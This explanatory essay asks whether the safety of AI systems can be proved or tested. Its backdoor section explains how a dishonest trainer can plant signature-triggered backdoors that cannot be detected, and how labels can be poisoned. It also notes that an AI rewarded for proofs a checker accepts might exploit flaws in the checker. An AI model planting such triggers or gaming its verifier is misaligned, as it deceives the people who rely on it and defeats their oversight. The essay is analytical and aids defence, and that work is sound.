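Under the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safe product can still carry some risk, so evidence that a product is safe does not show that it is free of risk. The guide treats absolute safety as an ideal to balance against what is achievable. It warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, whereas the guide uses it to mean protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm.

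A definition can't show that zero risk is impossible, because a developer could reply that it uses "safe" more strictly. For a single hazard, the ISO/IEC guide even recommends aiming for zero risk. Its first choice for reducing risk is inherently safe design, which can eliminate a hazard. For example, a chatbot with no connection to a pharmacy cannot order the wrong drug, whatever it writes. The guide ranks this above guards, which can fail, and instructions, which users may ignore.

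Such a claim is absolute, but it covers only one route to harm and is true only if the hazard is actually gone. Anthropic's test environments, for example, turned out to have internet access that the company had not intended.

### One counterexample is enough

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out around 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The claim that the chatbot never tells a heart attack patient to rest covers every message a patient might send. A single bad answer would refute it, but proving it by testing would require trying every message. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, there are about 10^74 possible 20-word messages, too many to try even if only one in a trillion made sense.

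Finite testing can prove a universal claim when there are few enough cases to test them all. Suppose an acne app asks 12 yes-or-no questions and always gives the same output for the same answers. The form can be filled in only 4,096 ways, so a tester can try every one and establish that the current version of the app never recommends two creams that react badly together.

Dijkstra argued against relying on tests alone. He wanted programmers to reason about a program's structure and prove it correct, rather than accept that doubt must remain.

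### A hundred thousand years of testing

Most people would accept a risk above zero if it were small enough. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

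By the formula for clean samples, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single system. In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a stricter example, in which the chance of failure is one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. They calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure:

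| Copies running at once | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what a tester with no prior opinion should believe. If the system has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, its chance of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. A tester who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours has to observe a billion first.

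Both papers discuss whether other evidence could fill the gap. One approach is to keep fixing faults and extrapolate from the improvement. But the faults that cause failures most often are removed first, so each repair tends to help less than the one before. In one military system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

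A developer's record of reliable products gives only limited support for trusting the next one. If all *n* earlier products were reliable enough, a tester who started with no opinion would give the next product a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of being reliable enough too. Ten successes give 92%, which is far from one failure in a billion hours. This calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

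A developer could also have several systems check each other. Suppose the chatbot and two other models each misjudge one emergency in 100. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong in only one emergency in a million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested this kind of assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and a description of chest pain that confuses one model may well confuse the other two.

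The statistical argument is weaker for chatbots than for aircraft, because a developer can run many copies of a chatbot cheaply. To show that the chatbot harms at most one patient per billion conversations, the developer would need about three billion conversations without harm. If each takes ten seconds, 10,000 copies could finish in five weeks. But someone would have to judge three billion answers, and the patients would have to be simulated. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients' results were unrelated to those of real people.

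Hours of real use also accumulate quickly. If 100 million people each use a chatbot for an hour a month, the total reaches a billion hours in ten months. But this evidence arrives after release, the developer may have changed the model by then, and many harms go unreported. There is therefore a limit to how small a risk a developer can demonstrate in time for the result to be useful, and no amount of testing can lower the statistical upper bound on the risk to zero.

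### What no program can decide

Proofs do not have this limit, since a single proof can cover infinitely many cases. People often argue from the theory of computation that proofs of safety are impossible too, usually citing a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that, for any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no checker can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

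Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print "stay at home". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints "stay at home" if P finishes. Running the checker on this new program would show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

The theorem is about a checker that must handle every program and always give an answer. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and engineers have published many of these. It also doesn't apply directly to a neural network of fixed size with a limit on the length of its input. Such a network has finitely many possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all, although in practice this would take far too long.

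A checker can also avoid the problem by sometimes answering "don't know". Suppose an AI agent writes programs, and a checker lets a program run only if it can prove that the program leaves patients' records alone. The checker will reject some harmless programs, which makes the agent somewhat less useful, but it will never approve a harmful one if the proofs are sound.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents a related limit that more computing power cannot remove. Any sound verification system can handle only a limited amount of information, and some individual cases contain more than that. No such system can therefore certify everything, but a developer can respond by building AI systems simple enough to certify.

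### Backdoors that nobody can find

A result about deliberate sabotage is harder to avoid. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell customers a small change to their applications, such as different final digits in the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

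One method uses digital signatures, the codes that let a recipient check who sent a message. The company adds a mechanism that changes the model's answer if a valid signature is hidden in the application. Only somebody with the secret key can produce a valid signature. Even if the bank runs as many test applications as it can, it has practically no chance of finding one on which the honest and sabotaged models give different answers.

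A bank that could inspect the model's insides might spot this mechanism. But for certain simple models, including networks with a single hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a company can plant a backdoor that even someone with the whole model and the training data has no efficient way to detect. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. Any practical check that passes a model trained without tampering will almost always pass the backdoored one too.

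These results depend on certain mathematical problems being hard, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. They also require a dishonest trainer, so they aren't evidence that a given model has a backdoor. The bank may be able to protect itself even without detecting a backdoor. It could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company used them. It could also add random noise to each application, which can disrupt the hidden signal if the bank knows roughly how large the signal is. A little extra training is less reliable, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

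*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers have limits too when they can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. If the model can learn the secret trigger rule from those examples, a defender with the model and equally many labelled examples can learn it as well. In tests on four language models, both succeeded when the rule was learnable and did no better than chance when it was not. But a defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, and the result concerns reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. A clean inspection therefore cannot rule out sabotage by whoever trained the model.

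### The case for guaranteed safety

Some prominent researchers think AI developers should aim for guarantees anyway. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone will never justify enough confidence in very capable systems, and that developers should have to demonstrate safety as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. The group includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Its proposal has three parts:

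- **A safety specification** describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- **A verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it does not.

For a delivery robot, the specification might be that the robot never touches a person. The world model would describe how the robot moves and brakes and how fast people can walk. It does not have to predict what any particular person will do, because the verifier can check every movement a person could make. Engineers already prove properties like this for some robots and aircraft controllers.

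Dalrymple and colleagues support their case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade, which suggests that understanding a design can achieve more than testing it.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A developer who relies on tests, for instance, assumes that future use will resemble the test cases. They add that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for 100 steps is safe in reality with probability at least 0.999^100, or about 90%. For 1,000 steps, that minimum falls to about 37%.

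Dalrymple and colleagues defend the method well in their reply, but they also concede that the guarantee is only as good as the model, and they do not promise absolute safety.

They also acknowledge that the specification can be hard to write, giving the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the patient and the world. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to determine what it believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

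### What a proof covers

The best-known example of verified software is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which keeps the programs on a computer from interfering with each other. Its developers proved that its code does what its specification says. They also publish a list of what the proof takes for granted, in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The assumptions include these:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
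- About 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors are correct.
- About 1,200 lines that start the system up have done their job.
- Other devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the system.

A separate proof shows that secrets do not leak through the channels included in its model. It does not cover other channels, such as a program guessing a secret from how long an operation takes. The developers write that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world", since a cosmic ray can change the memory of a perfectly verified computer.

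These assumptions can fail. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found after a search of more than eight months, in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. In one system, the connecting code relied on every request arriving in one piece, and the server crashed when one arrived in two.

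The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, although they searched for them specifically and such bugs are common in unverified systems. The proofs had worked, and they had also narrowed the search for faults to a few hundred lines at the edges of the verified code.

A proof also depends on the program that checks it. In July 2026, the developers of Lean (2026), a widely used proof checker, fixed a flaw that let a malicious program get any statement, even a false one, accepted as proved. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another way to do this. Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different results for one operation on text, and the company used the mismatch to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's report on the proof listed the compiler as an extra assumption, so a careful reader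 could have noticed the problem.

Someone has to exploit such flaws in a proof checker on purpose, so they give little reason to doubt an ordinary machine-checked proof. They matter more if the proof comes from an AI system that earns a reward whenever the checker accepts its work. Running a second, separately written checker helps, although one researcher showed that a single false proof could exploit flaws in two checkers at once.

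### Cheaper proofs and hard specifications

Until recently, the main reason most software had no proofs was the labor they required. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about half a working day per line of code.

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. In 2026, Anthropic announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, for files under a gigabyte. kirancodes's blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using an AI agent to test the program on 105 million inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in Lean's supporting software, which the proof assumed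 to be correct. It also found a way to crash the part of the program that reads archive files, which no proof covered.

Even when proofs are easy to produce, the developer must still decide what to prove. The developer of the medical chatbot could prove that the app displays advice to call an ambulance whenever a message contains the words "chest pain". But a patient might instead write that an elephant is sitting on his chest. The proof would still be correct if the app then told him to rest.

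AI can help write specifications too, but it makes mistakes that are hard to see. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when software translates plain language into formal specifications, the result is usually well formed but often has the wrong meaning. A proof based on a specification with the wrong meaning gives false assurance. The survey also describes a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

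Proofs are more promising for the software around an AI model than for the model's judgement. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests verifying that an agent can act only within approved systems, or that limits on copying data out always hold. These properties are much easier to define than harmful advice. A proof that a test environment has no route to the internet would cover even routes its designers overlooked, provided the proof used an accurate description of the network.

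ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked, has moved in this direction. In May 2026 it changed the plan of its *Safeguarded AI* programme to concentrate on tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that strong assurances of this kind were not yet possible for the behaviour of frontier models. Proofs have become easier to produce since then, but nobody has written a specification of good medical advice that a model could be proved to meet.

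### When companies promise too much

A company that overstates its product's safety can also break the law. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv Technologies of deceptively advertising the AI-powered scanners it sold to schools. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. The complaint said that a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. After the school made the scanners more sensitive, the false alarm rate reached 50%.

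Evolv settled with the FTC without paying a fine. The settlement required it to let some schools cancel their contracts and to stop making unsupported claims about how well its scanners detected weapons. Under the law the FTC enforces, a claim can be deceptive even if the company believed it. California's SB 53, by contrast, exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

A company that advertises a specific error rate can still face legal action if it cannot support the figure. Pieces Technologies sold software that summarises hospital patients' conditions for medical staff, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate, and they settled in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. If Pieces advertises such a figure again, it must either explain what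 the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate it.

To demonstrate the advertised rate, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries with no severe errors. At five minutes per summary, a doctor would need 25,000 hours to check them all, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

### Rewriting the claim

The developer of the medical chatbot could replace "our system is safe" with something like this:

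> During 2027, version 2.1 of our chatbot, with the chest-pain rule switched on, will lead to death or lasting damage in at most one in a million conversations, by advising a patient with an emergency to stay at home. This applies to adults who use it at home in English. We are 95% confident because we traced five million such conversations through hospital and death records and found one case. We assume that next year's patients will resemble last year's and that the records show every such harm. The claim does not cover deliberate attacks, and it lapses if we change the model.

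One case in five million is a rate of 0.2 per million, but the developer claims only one per million because chance could have kept the count low. It could separately make an absolute claim about the part it has proved: if a message contains the words "chest pain", the app displays advice to call an ambulance, as long as the phone and its operating system work as specified.

The developer should also say what evidence would lead it to withdraw the claim. If the true rate were one per million, the next five million conversations would contain about five cases. Twelve or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so a developer that counted 12 or more should withdraw the claim.
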